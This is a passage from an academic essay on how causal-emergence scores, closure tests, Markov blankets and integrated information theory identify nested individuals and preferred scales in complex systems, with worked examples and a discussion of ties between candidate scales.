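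The second researcher would also have to accept {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}, because each has an excess of 1 bit. {B, C, D} is especially odd, since B does not influence C or D. It qualifies because A influences both B and D. The next states of B and D together reveal C's present state, though neither does alone. In contrast, φs would be zero for both sets and for the whole system, because nothing in {C, D} influences {A, B}. Accepting every set with a positive score allows nesting, but if the score is based on correlations, it also means accepting sets whose parts do not interact.

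Doubrovinski separates correlation from influence by changing one region of a system and checking where the change spreads. He applies this to a grid of on-off cells, where each cell's next state depends on whether an odd number of its four neighbours are on. A square pattern splits into four fronts that move apart and at certain times contain exact copies of the original. Half of one copy and half of another together contain as much information about the original as a complete copy does, so information and size are not enough to identify the original's descendants. Doubrovinski excludes such combinations by requiring each descendant to be a connected region.

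He also separates the question of which individuals exist from that of which scale is best. When he considers every possible starting region, the resulting individuals are nested. He identifies preferred scales with a test he calls autonomy. A region passes if changes inside it reach a later region in full, while changes in a ring around it have almost no effect on that later region. A region that fails can still be an individual. In the grid, the test gives the same result for all regions of the same shape, so it does not single out the original pattern.

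In an article from the Santa Fe Institute, Krakauer says that "what we find depends on what the observer is capable of seeing." In the system of four units, it also depends on the observer's comparison rule, because two people who can see everything about the system will still disagree about its individuals if they use different rules.

### Groups of species in simulated ecosystems

Rajpal and colleagues applied the organismal score to the Tangled Nature model, a simulation of evolving species. A string of ten binary digits identifies each species, so there are 1,024 possible species. Members die at random and reproduce with a probability that depends on crowding and on which other species are present. The links between species are random and can be helpful or harmful. An offspring with a mutated digit belongs to a different species from its parent.

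At low mutation rates, a small set of species usually coexists for a long time until a disruptive mutant appears and another set takes over. As the mutation rate rises, these stable periods shorten. Beyond a rate of about 0.05, which Rajpal and colleagues call the error threshold, no stable set of species forms.

They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations for each mutation rate. They estimated mutual information across all the runs at the same moment, rather than over time within one run, because the populations do not settle into a fixed distribution. They scored groups of 1 to 15 species, starting with the most populous ones, and divided each group's score by its number of species. They justify this division on the grounds that estimates of mutual information become biased as the number of variables grows. Dividing also changes the ranking, because it allows a smaller group to score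 higher than a larger one that contains it, which is impossible with the raw scores.

At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had higher average scores than single species. The best size was five or six species at rates up to 0.03, and three at 0.04. At rates of 0.042 and 0.045, close to the error threshold, single species had the highest score.

A control simulation suggests that the interactions between species cause this pattern. When Rajpal and colleagues gave every interaction the same weight, they found no higher-level organization beyond pairs. In the original model, high-scoring groups of six had very unequal interactions, including those between predators and prey.

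The raised scores are good evidence that species in these groups predict one another. For a group of K species,

excess over single species = K × (group's score per species − average score of its members alone).

A group that scores higher per species than its members do alone therefore contains predictive information that the members lack separately. Such a group may still be divisible. A group of six could consist of two unrelated groups of three, just as the four-unit system consists of two pairs.

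Averaging over groups of the same size makes the best size even harder to interpret. In the four-unit example, only two of the six possible pairs score above zero, so the average score per unit is 0 for single units, 1/3 for pairs, 2/3 for trios and 1 for the whole. The average is highest at size four, although the real units have size two. Something similar could happen in the ecosystems if many of the sampled small groups cut across the real ones. Starting with the most populous species may reduce this problem, but a weakest-cut calculation for each group would be a better check. Rajpal and colleagues calculated an excess over parts only for single species paired with their environment. They used a version that corrects for redundancy because the simple excess can be negative. For example, two units that always match and keep their state score 1 bit together and 1 bit each, so their excess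 is −1.

Rajpal and colleagues go further and argue that natural selection acts on the persistence of whole groups. Their score measures how predictable a group's populations are, but a group could be predictable because its members keep one another in balance, without any competition between groups. The species in the stable set also change from one stable period to the next. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence for group-level organization than for group-level selection.

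Choosing the best-scoring group size for each mutation rate ranks the sizes but does not exclude any of them. At low mutation rates, all the group sizes from three to nine scored above single species, and at 0.03 and 0.04 the differences between the larger sizes were small. Groups of six scored highest at low rates and declined to zero near the error threshold, whereas single species peaked just before it. Single species therefore overtook groups while both still had some individuality. At 0.042, the environment still influenced groups of six, so they had some environment-determined individuality even after losing the lead. Rajpal and colleagues suggest that selection may act at several levels in tandem, and their scores are compatible with this.

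## Tests that several levels can pass at once

The measures in the previous sections rank candidates, so someone still has to decide how many high scorers to accept. A pass-or-fail test avoids that decision by judging each candidate separately, so a team and its company can both pass. Researchers have proposed two main tests. Closure concerns grain, and a coarse description passes if finer details would not improve predictions of its future. The other test uses Markov blankets to judge extent. A set of parts passes if a layer of intermediate states separates it statistically from everything outside.

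### Closure and lumpability

Let X be the present microstate, Z the present macrostate and Z′ the next macrostate. The macroscale is closed if

I(X; Z′ | Z) = 0,

which means that a person who knows Z learns nothing more about Z′ from X. Krakauer and colleagues use "closed" for a system whose environment adds nothing to predictions of its next state. Here the comparison is between two descriptions of the same system.

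*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gas in a container with two connected chambers. At each step, a random molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z of the n molecules are in the left chamber, the number there falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Both probabilities depend only on z, so knowing which molecules are where does not help predict the count. The count is closed even though it changes at random, because closure requires only that microscale details cannot improve predictions of the macroscale.

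In a Markov chain, a grouping of states is closed if it is exactly lumpable, meaning that all the states in any one group have the same total probability of moving to each group. The grouped system is then itself a Markov chain, whatever state it starts in. *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics* (2008) already proposed a test for emergence of this kind, in which higher-level states are emergent if they form a Markov coarse-graining of the lower-level dynamics.

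In the example chain, states 1, 2 and 3 lead to one another at random and state 4 leads to itself. The last column below gives I(X; Z′ | Z) when all four states are equally common.

| Grouping | Groupings of this kind | Exactly lumpable | Extra information from the microscale (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1)(2)(3)(4) | 1 | yes | 0 |
| (1,2)(3)(4) | 3 | yes | 0 |
| (1,2,3)(4) | 1 | yes | 0 |
| (1,2)(3,4) | 3 | no | 0.230 |
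| (1)(2)(3,4) | 3 | no | 0.230 |
| (1)(2,3,4) | 3 | no | 0.114 |
| (1,2,3,4) | 1 | yes | 0 |

Six of the 15 groupings pass. States 1, 2 and 3 have identical rows in the transition matrix, so any merger among them passes if state 4 is kept separate. Merging state 4 with only one or two of them fails, because state 4 always stays in its group and the others sometimes leave. In (1,2)(3,4), for example, state 3 moves to the first group with probability 2/3, while state 4 never does. Merging all four states passes because a system with one macrostate can only stay in it.

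Apart from that last grouping, the scales that pass are the same five that contributed CP in Jansma and Hoel's method. This match does not hold in general. The machine with two working modes gains CP when its modes are merged, but the merged scale fails the test because only mode 2 leads to "off". Conversely, in a cycle of four states, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1, the grouping (1,3)(2,4) passes because its two groups always alternate. It contributes no CP, however, because the full cycle already has the maximum.

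### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues use a broader definition that allows predictions from the macroscale's whole past. In the four-state cycle, the grouping (1,2)(3,4) produces the repeating sequence A, A, B, B. Someone who knows only that the system is in A cannot tell whether A or B comes next, so the grouping is not lumpable and fails the narrower definition. But the current and previous steps together determine the next one, so the grouping meets the broader definition.

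They also ask how a macroscale could be self-contained the way software is. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the electrons in the transistors. To make this precise, they use causal states, a concept from computational mechanics, which is a branch of complexity science. A causal state is a set of histories that all give the same predictions about the future. The causal states of a process and the transitions between them make up its ε-machine, the simplest model that predicts the process as well as possible.

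Rosas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of closure:

- Informational closure: the macroscale's history predicts its future as well as the microscale's history does.
- Causal closure: every difference between microscale histories that affects the macroscale's future is visible in the macroscale's own history.
- Computational closure: the causal states of the macroscale are groups of the causal states of the microscale.

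They prove that informational closure, which concerns the amount of information, is equivalent to causal closure, which concerns which distinctions matter. The two are equivalent because overlooking any relevant distinction always loses some information. The word "causal" still needs the usual caution, since the test identifies only the best available predictors if the recorded microscale leaves out a hidden influence.

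For groupings of present states, informational closure implies computational closure, but not the reverse. In one of Rosas and colleagues' examples, states 1 and 3 each lead to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to state 3 or 4. Group A contains states 1 and 2, and group B contains states 3 and 4. If the chain starts in each state equally often, the sequence of As and Bs looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Its ε-machine has a single causal state, which is trivially a grouping of the microscale's causal states, so the description is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because the current microstate determines the next letter. Computational closure alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a level can be understood without the details beneath it. Changing the chain's starting distribution can also remove computational closure, but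 it cannot remove exact lumpability.

### How closed levels fit together

Rosas and colleagues give an example with several closed levels. A walker moves at random around a network whose nodes form communities, with strong links within each community and weak links between them. Suppose two communities have ten nodes each and three have 20. The walker's next community depends on its present community but not on its exact node, so the description by community is closed. A coarser description, which records only whether the walker is in a small or a large community, is also closed. The same walk therefore has at least three closed levels, with 80, five and two states, and accepting one is no reason to reject the others.

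Closed groupings form a lattice within the lattice of all partitions, so any two have a finest closed grouping above both and a coarsest closed grouping below both. From bottom to top, the lattice for the example chain consists of the microscale, the three groupings that merge a pair, (1,2,3)(4), and the single block.

Rosas and colleagues go further and call this a sublattice, which would mean that combining the details of two closed descriptions always gives another closed one. This fails for some noisy chains. Suppose that two displays each show a fresh coin toss at every step, and a hidden switch, reset at random each step, determines whether the next two tosses will match. Knowing the switch helps to predict the pair of tosses but not either toss alone, so a description of either display is closed, but a description of both is not.

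Along a path of coarser and coarser closed levels, the information that the microscale's past carries about its future also splits into non-negative amounts that add up to the total. If the four-state cycle starts in each state equally often, the total is 2 bits. One bit belongs to the odd-or-even level, and the finer description adds the other. In the example chain, all 0.811 bits belong to (1,2,3)(4), and the finer descriptions add nothing. This calculation credits the coarsest level first, whereas Jansma and Hoel's starts with the microscale, which keeps its full score.

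### Dynamical independence and the choice of a tolerance

Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth developed a version of informational closure called dynamical independence, which Rosas and colleagues extended. A macroscopic variable Z is dynamically independent of the microscale X if

T(X → Z) = H(Zₜ | past of Z) − H(Zₜ | past of Z, past of X) = 0.

T is the transfer entropy, which measures how much the microscale's past reduces uncertainty about the macroscale's present beyond what the macroscale's own past does. Barnett and Seth call this amount dynamical dependence. A variable passes when it is zero, and higher values mean the variable is further from passing. A summary that is independent of another independent summary is also independent of the microscale. In a simulated system with nine variables, Barnett and Seth found an independent summary with two dimensions nested inside one with six.

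They accept that many systems have no perfectly independent macroscale, so they search for the variables with the lowest dependence at each number of dimensions. They treat the results at all sizes together as a portrait of the system. They compare candidates only with others of the same size, so they don't have to choose one size as the best.

Closure tests on measured data need some tolerance, just as Hoel's consistency check does. If state 1 of the example chain switched to state 4 once in a thousand steps, while states 2 and 3 never did, only three of the six groupings would remain exactly lumpable: the microscale, the grouping that merges states 2 and 3, and the single block. The two-state description would fail an exact test, although it would be as good as before for most purposes.

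A tolerance solves this problem but again requires a choice. If all three states of the machine with two working modes are equally common, I(X; Z′ | Z) is 0.072 bits for the merged description, which therefore passes with a tolerance of 0.1 bits but fails with one of 0.05 bits. An engineer who wants to know when the machine will switch off might prefer the stricter limit, while someone who only needs a rough forecast might not.

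How far a grouping misses exact closure also depends on how common each state is, which either the system's behavior or the experimenter determines. In the example chain, the grouping (1,2)(3,4) misses by 0.230 bits when the states are equally common. If only one run in a hundred is in state 4 and the rest are spread evenly over the other states, it misses by 0.015 bits, because the mistake rarely matters. Exact lumpability depends only on the transition matrix.

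Statistical significance does not remove the choice either. If an analyst accepts a level whenever the data provide no significant evidence that the microscale adds information, the result depends on the length of the recording. Tests on longer recordings can detect smaller departures, so a level that passes with a short recording might fail with a longer one even if the system has not changed. It would be better to choose the largest prediction error acceptable for the task and report how the set of levels changes with that limit. Supporters of closure can fairly say that this limit is easier to interpret than a threshold on a causal score, because it measures how much predictive accuracy a user loses by ignoring the details.

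### When passing is too easy

Merging everything into a single block is the simplest example of a useless level that passes. Liu and Zhang point out that it meets many requirements of consistency between levels. In their framework, a coarse-graining counts as emergence only if it also does more than relabel and improves some attribute. This rules out the single block for most attributes, but somebody has to choose the attribute.

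Noise can also pass. If one component of a system follows a pattern and another is a fresh coin toss at each step, the coin toss is a closed description because nothing else in the system helps to predict it. If two components always carry the same information, describing either one may give a closed level, and a simple count of closed levels would include the same information twice.

Rosas and colleagues reply that the useful levels are in the lattice of ε-machines, where the number of groupings matters less. Two descriptions with equivalent causal states carry out the same computation, so they count once. Noise and the single block count as trivial because each has only one causal state.

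In the example chain, a history that ends in state 1, 2 or 3 always gives the same prediction, and a history that ends in state 4 gives another. If both kinds of history occur, the microscale has two causal states, and so do the four coarser groupings that leave state 4 alone. All five therefore count as one computation, and the single block counts as the trivial one. The eight-state chain with seven interchangeable states has 878 exactly lumpable groupings, which also reduce to one computation and the trivial one. This count is more sensible than the 877 contributing scales in Jansma and Hoel's method, because it treats the states' interchangeability as one fact.

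The same approach can distinguish a closed level that carries information from one that is closed only trivially. Rosas and colleagues compare two rules for a ring of on-off cells. Under both, whether the number of "on" cells is odd or even stays constant after the first step, and the odd-or-even description is closed. One rule preserves whether the starting number was odd or even, so the description stores 1 bit about the past. The other always makes the number even, so after one step the description stores nothing.

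The remaining levels can still be nested. The four-state cycle has three different ε-machines, with four, two and one causal states, so the odd-or-even level is kept. However, ε-machines are hard to estimate for large systems, which Rosas and colleagues name as the main obstacle to using the method on real data.

### Valid descriptions and causal contributions

Hoel objects instead that closure shows a macroscale is a valid description, but not that it contributes anything beyond the microscale. For example, the odd-or-even description of the four-state cycle is closed but adds no CP.

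*Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology, sociology and computer science, raises a related doubt about how the three kinds of closure relate to novelty, which some people take to be the mark of emergence. A closed macroscale contains only information already in the microscale, so it is novel at most in that it follows simple rules of its own.

A defender of closure can reply that self-contained levels are valuable even when they add no causal strength. A manager who needs to know only whether a project is at an odd or an even stage can ignore half the information in the full cycle. In the gas example, setting the number of molecules in each chamber gives as much control over future numbers as possible. Rosas and colleagues also discuss simulations of refugees moving between locations. Under certain conditions, researchers can predict the exact probabilities of different numbers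 of people in each camp without following individuals, which saves a lot of computing when there are many more people than camps.

Hoel's own path method uses both kinds of test, since it checks a macroscale's consistency before calculating its causal contribution. A researcher needs a closure test to find which levels can be studied separately, and also needs a measure of strength to find where causal links become stronger.

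Hoel also complains that tests based on mutual information depend on the states a system happens to visit. This criticism is fair for dynamical dependence estimated from recordings, but it does not apply to exact lumpability, because anyone with the transition matrix can check lumpability without choosing a starting distribution.

### Nested Markov blankets

Closure is too strict as a test for the boundary of a living thing, because an animal constantly responds to its surroundings. A Markov blanket allows influence across a boundary as long as it passes through the states in between. Let μ be the internal states, η the external states and b the blanket. The condition is

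p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b),

or equivalently I(μ; η | b) = 0. Once a person knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside.

The term "Markov blanket" comes from Judea Pearl's work on networks of variables. The neuroscientist Karl Friston applied it to living systems as part of the free energy principle, the theory that things that persist behave as if they were making and testing predictions about their surroundings. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inward, and active states, which carry it outward. For a cell, the blanket might be the membrane with its receptors and channels.

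A line of seven units shows how one blanket can sit inside another. Suppose that each unit depends directly only on its neighbours.

| Internal units | Blanket | External units |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 and 5 | 1, 2, 6 and 7 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 7 |

Units 3 and 5 are the blanket of the smaller system and part of the inside of the larger one. Both rows meet the condition, so there is no need to choose between them.

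In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) propose that living things form a hierarchy of Markov blankets made of Markov blankets, from individual cells to whole people. A cell has its own blanket, and a group of cells can assemble into an organ or an organism with a blanket of its own. The outermost boundary could extend beyond the skin to include parts of the local environment.

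Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, simulated how such a hierarchy might form. The elements in their simulation sent each other signals and adjusted themselves to reduce free energy, a measure of how badly their signals fitted a built-in model. When signals travelled only short distances, the elements arranged themselves into structures resembling cells and organelles, with some elements inside and others at the boundary. Groups of these structures could then form a larger blanket.

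The simulation shows that blankets can form at several levels under one set of rules. It is weaker evidence that they would form without guidance, because the built-in model included the assumption that each element belonged to a larger structure with a blanket. Palacios and colleagues compare this assumption to genetic information, which is reasonable for cells in a developing embryo but would be harder to justify for a loose collection of organisms or for employees who only share a building.

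### Blankets in models and boundaries in the world

The bare condition of having a Markov blanket is even easier to meet than closure. In a network like the line of seven units, every set of units has a blanket, because the set's neighbours separate it from the rest. For example, units 2 and 6 together have the blanket 1, 3, 5 and 7, with unit 4 outside, though nobody would call these two distant units an individual.

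Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that having a blanket is not enough for autonomy. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam can synchronize, and each has a blanket, but neither is alive. They reserve full autonomy for systems that can also select actions by anticipating the consequences. This excludes the clocks and probably most arbitrary sets, while still allowing nested individuals. But then the requirement for anticipation mostly determines which systems count as autonomous, and the blanket only marks where a candidate might begin and end.

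Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to treating a statistical tool as a physical boundary. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a researcher's model of a system, from "Friston blankets", which supposedly separate real things from their surroundings. The mathematics supports statements about conditional independence between variables in a model. Concluding that a blanket is the edge of an organism requires further assumptions about how the model relates to the world.

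The blankets in the team of AI agents depend on which variables the analyst includes, even though the team itself stays the same. Suppose all four agents read the same instructions from a shared file and have no other contact. If the model includes the file, the file separates each agent from the other three, because the agents' behaviour is independent once the instructions are known. If the analyst leaves the file out, the agents' behaviour is correlated, and the blanket around each agent generally consists of the other three.

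A real barrier can also fail the test. For example, suppose a membrane takes a random state, on or off, at each step, while the inside and outside both copy its previous state. The inside and outside never affect each other directly, but they always match. Given the membrane's present state, they share 1 bit of information, so the membrane is not a Markov blanket for the states at that moment. Adding the membrane's previous state to the blanket fixes this, but the analyst has to know that the past matters.

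Critics charge that supporters of blankets confuse a model with the world. Supporters can reasonably reply that every scientific claim about a boundary relies on some model, and that some models are better than others. If researchers include the important variables, test the connections by intervention and find the same separation each time, the boundary is not arbitrary. Dewhurst's suggestion that causal emergence identifies real patterns could apply to blankets too, since it may be an objective fact that one set of variables screens off another.

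This reply supports the view that blankets can reveal real structure at several levels, but it does not show that every structure with a blanket is an individual. For a cell, there is independent evidence that the membrane keeps the inside in working order and that the cell dies if the membrane breaks. For a department or a team of agents, a researcher would need similar evidence that the boundary helps the group persist, as well as evidence that it separates two sets of variables in a model.

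## When scores tie or peak at several scales

Several levels can pass a closure test together, so nobody has to choose between them. A view that accepts only the best scale needs a winner, and the scores do not always give a clear one. There are four ways this can happen:

- Exact tie: two or more candidates share the highest score.
- Several local maxima: more than one candidate scores higher than everything close to it, such as any description one merger away, even if only one has the highest score overall.
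- Plateau: many candidates score almost the same, as the larger groups of species did in some of the simulated ecosystems.
- Changing winner: a different candidate comes first when the system changes slightly or when the researcher switches to another measure.

### A second chain with two equal peaks

A chain with four states in two pairs shows most of these problems. States 1 and 2 both lead to state 1 or state 2, each with probability 1/2, and states 3 and 4 behave the same way within their pair. Hoel used a larger version, with eight states in two classes, to argue for CP over EI.

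At the microscale, all four next states are equally likely overall, so H(E) is 2 bits. Knowing the present state still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next, so EI is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The description (1,2)(3,4) has two states, each of which always leads to itself, so its EI is also 1 bit.

Now suppose each state stays put with probability 0.55 and moves to its partner with probability 0.45. The remaining uncertainty at the microscale falls to 0.993 bits, and EI rises to 1.007.

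| Grouping | EI, even chances | CP, even chances | EI, staying put 55% | CP, staying put 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1)(2)(3)(4) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.007 | 0.504 |
| (1,2)(3)(4) or (1)(2)(3,4) | 0.918 | 0.579 | 0.923 | 0.582 |
| (1,2)(3,4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With even chances, the microscale and the pairs tie on EI. They are also separate peaks, because merging only one pair lowers EI to 0.918. An analyst who broke ties by choosing the simpler description would pick the pairs, but would have to switch to the microscale after the small change in probabilities. On CP, the pairs score highest by a wide margin in both cases.

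The pairs could not have had higher EI than the microscale. When all the groups are the same size, setting each group equally often amounts to setting each microstate equally often. Aaronson's argument then applies, so the coarse description cannot carry more information than the fine one. A search for maximum EI therefore cannot find causal emergence in any description that divides the states evenly, however noisy the microscale is.

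The lead of 0.007 bits reflects a real difference, since states 1 and 2 now have slightly different futures and knowing which one is present slightly improves predictions. But the pairs behave as before. Each still leads to itself with certainty, and the grouping is still exactly lumpable. If only the scale with the highest EI were real, the pairs would have stopped being real because of an internal change that did not affect their behaviour as pairs. It is more reasonable to say that the finer description has gained a little detail.

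Sampling error makes small leads even less trustworthy. Suppose the chances are even, but an analyst has to estimate them from recordings. By luck, the estimated probability of staying in state 1 will almost always differ slightly from that of moving from state 2 to state 1. That difference looks like information, so the estimated EI of the microscale will almost always be above 1 bit, and the analyst would conclude that the microscale wins when the two scales are exactly tied. Distinguishing a true probability of 0.55 from 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 400 observations of a state.

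Hoel leaves some of this choice to the researcher. A researcher who wants a single scale for modelling can take the one with the highest CP, or restore the size term, log₂ n, and weigh it against gains in CP. In the second chain, choosing the highest CP gives the pairs, while restoring the full size term gives a tie or the microscale.

### A winner that changes gradually

In the original example chain, where states 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable and state 4 never changes, the highest-scoring scale changes more than once. Suppose the chain stays in each of the first three states with some probability and otherwise moves to either of the other two with equal probability.

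| Probability of staying put | EI of (1)(2)(3)(4) | EI of (1,2)(3)(4) and its two equivalents | EI of (1,2,3)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.811 | 0.918 | 1 |
| 0.62 | 0.996 | 1.014 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1.114 | 1.077 | 1 |

As the probability of staying put rises smoothly, the two-state description has the highest EI until about 0.60. Between about 0.60 and 0.65, the three descriptions that merge one pair of the interchangeable states tie exactly for the highest EI. Above that range, the microscale has the highest EI. At 0.62, the scores form a plateau, with all five descriptions within 0.02 bits of one another.

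Local maxima cause a different problem, because a search can stop at one and miss a higher score elsewhere. Large systems have too many groupings to check, so Hoel suggests coarse-graining step by step until the gains in CP become negligible. He warns that the threshold for a negligible gain must be small enough, or the path long enough, to avoid stopping at a local maximum. For example, in the chain with two cycles of four states, a search that stopped at the first loss of CP would select the microscale and miss the better two-state description.

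Searches over boundaries have the same weakness. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, simulated eight units, five of which formed a loop of strong connections. They started with one unit of the loop and added the others in turn. φs stayed low for the first four sets, because a cut could always separate the newest unit without breaking a strong connection. φs rose sharply only when the fifth unit closed the loop. A researcher who added one unit at a time and stopped when the score failed to improve could miss the loop.

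The simulated universe contained three complexes, with φs values of 0.49, 0.12 and 0.06. In IIT, a peak rules out only candidates that overlap with it, so even the weakest of the three, a very noisy pair, counted as a complex.

### Rules for tied candidates

When scales tie in CP, Hoel's path method picks the one with the most states, because merging further brings no gain. For example, if each state in a four-state chain always leads back to itself, every grouping except the single block has a CP of 1, so the method picks the microscale. But this rule cannot choose between groupings with the same number of states, so it would not settle a tie like the one between the three equivalent descriptions in the table above.

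Under IIT's stricter rule, a complex must have a higher φs than every system it overlaps, so if two overlapping systems tie for the highest φs, neither qualifies. According to Marshall and colleagues, neither is definite and each excludes the other. The researcher removes the tied systems and continues the search. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* has the same rule, which is to choose the next best system that is unique.

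The rule can have strange results. Suppose {A, B} and {B, C} both score 3, {A, B, C} scores 2, and every other set scores less than 1. The researcher removes the two tied pairs, and {A, B, C} becomes the complex, even though it contains two sets with higher scores. If the score of {A, B} then rises only slightly, to 3.01, the tie disappears, {A, B} becomes the complex, and C is left out.

The rule avoids an arbitrary choice between the tied pairs by accepting something that exists less than either of them. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that what exists is what exists the most.

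On its own, the strict inequality in Marshall and colleagues' 2026 definition of a complex would also disqualify {A, B, C}, and no set containing A, B or C could be a complex. The definition therefore needs its further rule about removing tied systems. Ties can also occur between grains. At the noise level where the two noisy AND gates and their macro unit α have equal φs, neither description satisfies the inequality.

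*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* traces ties to symmetries in a system's wiring or in the rules its units follow. But symmetry does not always produce a tie for first place. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) studied a ring in which each unit switches on if an odd number of units among itself and its next two clockwise neighbours are on. He proved that the whole ring is a complex if it has at least eight units and the number of units is not a multiple of three. Its φs is above 4 in every state, while every smaller part scores below 4. He checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

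The ring is completely symmetric, so when all its units are on, any section has the same φs as the equivalent sections elsewhere in the ring. The whole ring has no equivalent, but if a section had been the best candidate, it and the equivalent sections overlapping it would have excluded one another.

### Ties inside the calculation of Φ

A different kind of tie can give one system many values of Φ, even if no other system competes with it. Hanson and Walker (2023) studied this problem in IIT 3.0, the previous version of the theory, in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*.

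Calculating Φ in that version involves finding the cause and effect of each subset of the system's units. The cause is the set of units whose past the subset constrains most irreducibly, and the effect is the corresponding set for the future. Sometimes two sets tie, with the same irreducibility score but different probability distributions. The next step uses those distributions, so the choice between the tied sets can change Φ.

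Hanson and Walker wrote a program that follows every choice instead of picking one. For a system of one AND gate and one OR gate, it found 83 values of Φ, including zero. For a three-unit part of a model of the yeast cell cycle, it found 244 values between 0 and 0.83 bits, where the published value was 0.09. Only one of the ten systems they list, a pair of units that copy each other, had a single value. The standard software hid the problem by selecting the cause or effect with the most units and, if several still tied, taking the first on its list.

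In *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, Moon (2019) explains why IIT cannot accept all the tied causes. Suppose one subset of neurons had two causes, one contributing red to a person's visual field and the other contributing blue. The two colours would overlap in her experience, which the exclusion axiom forbids. Moon concludes that each subset can have only one cause and one effect.

He proposes rejecting all the tied options. If either of two tied causes could disappear without lowering the irreducibility score, neither makes a difference from the system's own point of view, so neither exists for it. Hanson and Walker consider this perhaps the most principled solution, but object that it gives the AND and OR gates a Φ of zero. Both gates combine information from different inputs, and cutting an input changes what they can do.

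Hanson and Walker review three other solutions. Choosing the largest or smallest tied set does not help when the sets are the same size. Adding up the tied values gives a unique number but discards the shapes of the distributions, which are supposed to determine what the experience is like.

In IIT 4.0, the researcher resolves these ties by choosing the causes and effects that maximize the system's total Φ. Mayeux's formal version likewise defines Φ as the highest value over all permitted choices. That value is unique even if several choices reach it, but this doesn't settle whether those choices describe the same experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* claims only that they generally do in highly symmetric systems.

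None of these ties is between a team and its members, or between a fine grain and a coarse one, but in IIT 3.0 they could affect such comparisons indirectly, because researchers identified complexes by their Φ. If one candidate's Φ could be anything from 0 to 0.83 and an overlapping candidate had a Φ of 0.4, the winner would depend on an arbitrary choice. IIT 4.0 avoids this indirect effect by identifying complexes by their φs, which researchers calculate before looking for the causes and effects of subsets. Ties at that later stage can still change how much consciousness the theory assigns to a complex, but not which system is the complex.

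### What the possible responses cost

For someone who only needs a model, the simplest response is a tie-breaking rule. Choosing the least reduced scale keeps the most detail without lowering CP. Such a rule is less convincing as an account of what exists, because the score was supposed to be the reason for preferring one candidate, and tied candidates have the same score. A supporter of the single-scale view has to add a second reason or, like IIT's supporters, reject all the tied candidates. A pluralist can accept them all and needs a rule only to avoid counting the same structure twice.

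Researchers could instead report every scale close to the maximum. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, the second chain has two acceptable scales on EI, the microscale and the pairs, before and after the small change in probabilities. Researchers would give up the claim that there is one best scale but could still reject the other 13 groupings. This approach creates a much bigger problem for consciousness, because a brain with one neuron left out could again count as an additional mind.

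Reporting a plateau is less of a problem for pluralists, but they cannot take the number of scales on it as the number of levels. On the first chain's plateau, for example, three of the five scales differ only in which two of the interchangeable states they merge.

Another option is to require stability. An analyst varies the estimated probabilities within their margin of error and names a winner only if the same scale stays ahead. This is good scientific practice, and it would prevent conclusions based on a lead of 0.007 bits. But sometimes no scale would win. A researcher choosing a model can accept that, but the single-scale view requires an answer about what exists now. It would be odd if a system's existence depended on its score under slightly different conditions. Without a stability requirement, the theory implies sudden switches, as in Schwitzgebel's case of the tiny organism. Mayeux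 notes that integrated information can jump when the wiring changes slightly.

The pluralist method of Jansma and Hoel handles the small change in the second chain better. The microscale's contribution rises from 0.500 to 0.504, and the pairs' contribution falls from 0.421 to 0.418. The number of contributing scales is less stable, since it remains four as long as there is any noise within both pairs but falls to one when every state always leads back to itself. Pluralists can therefore report the sizes of the contributions with more confidence than their number, unless they set a minimum size for a contribution to count.

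Accepting every local maximum would allow several scales without a tolerance. In the second chain, the microscale and the pairs both remain local maxima of EI until the probability of staying put reaches about 0.70, so this result is more stable than the choice of a single winner. But accepting every local maximum means abandoning the single-scale view, and supporters of IIT who did so for consciousness would have to allow overlapping minds.

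It creates problems for pluralists too. They must decide which candidates count as neighbours, since a peak among single mergers may not be a peak if larger steps are allowed. They may also lose scales they want to keep. On CP, the second chain has only one local maximum, the pairs, so the microscale would not count even though Jansma and Hoel's method gives it the largest contribution.

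## Arguments for one level and for many

A score can rank overlapping levels, but concluding that only the top-ranked level is real requires a further premise. Philosophers have argued about a premise of this kind for decades, mostly in debates over whether a thought can cause a bodily movement.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim aimed his causal exclusion argument at non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. A property supervenes on others if it cannot change unless they change. Its realizer is the lower-level property that underlies it on a given occasion. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for some fruit, a pattern of firing neurons realizes this intention, and the monkey reaches.

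1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The intention supervenes on the firing pattern but is not identical to it.
3. If one property is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
4. The firing pattern is sufficient for the reach, so the intention does not cause it.

Premise 3 is the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states it more broadly, as the claim that no event has more than one sufficient cause. Some versions exempt real overdetermination, as when two members of a firing squad hit their victim at the same moment. But it would be an incredible coincidence if every deliberate action had two independent causes.

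The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that the argument threatens any property that different physical arrangements can realize, not just mental properties. These include properties that biologists and geologists study. Some philosophers conclude that the argument must be wrong. Others answer that the causal claims of biology and geology are also open to question.

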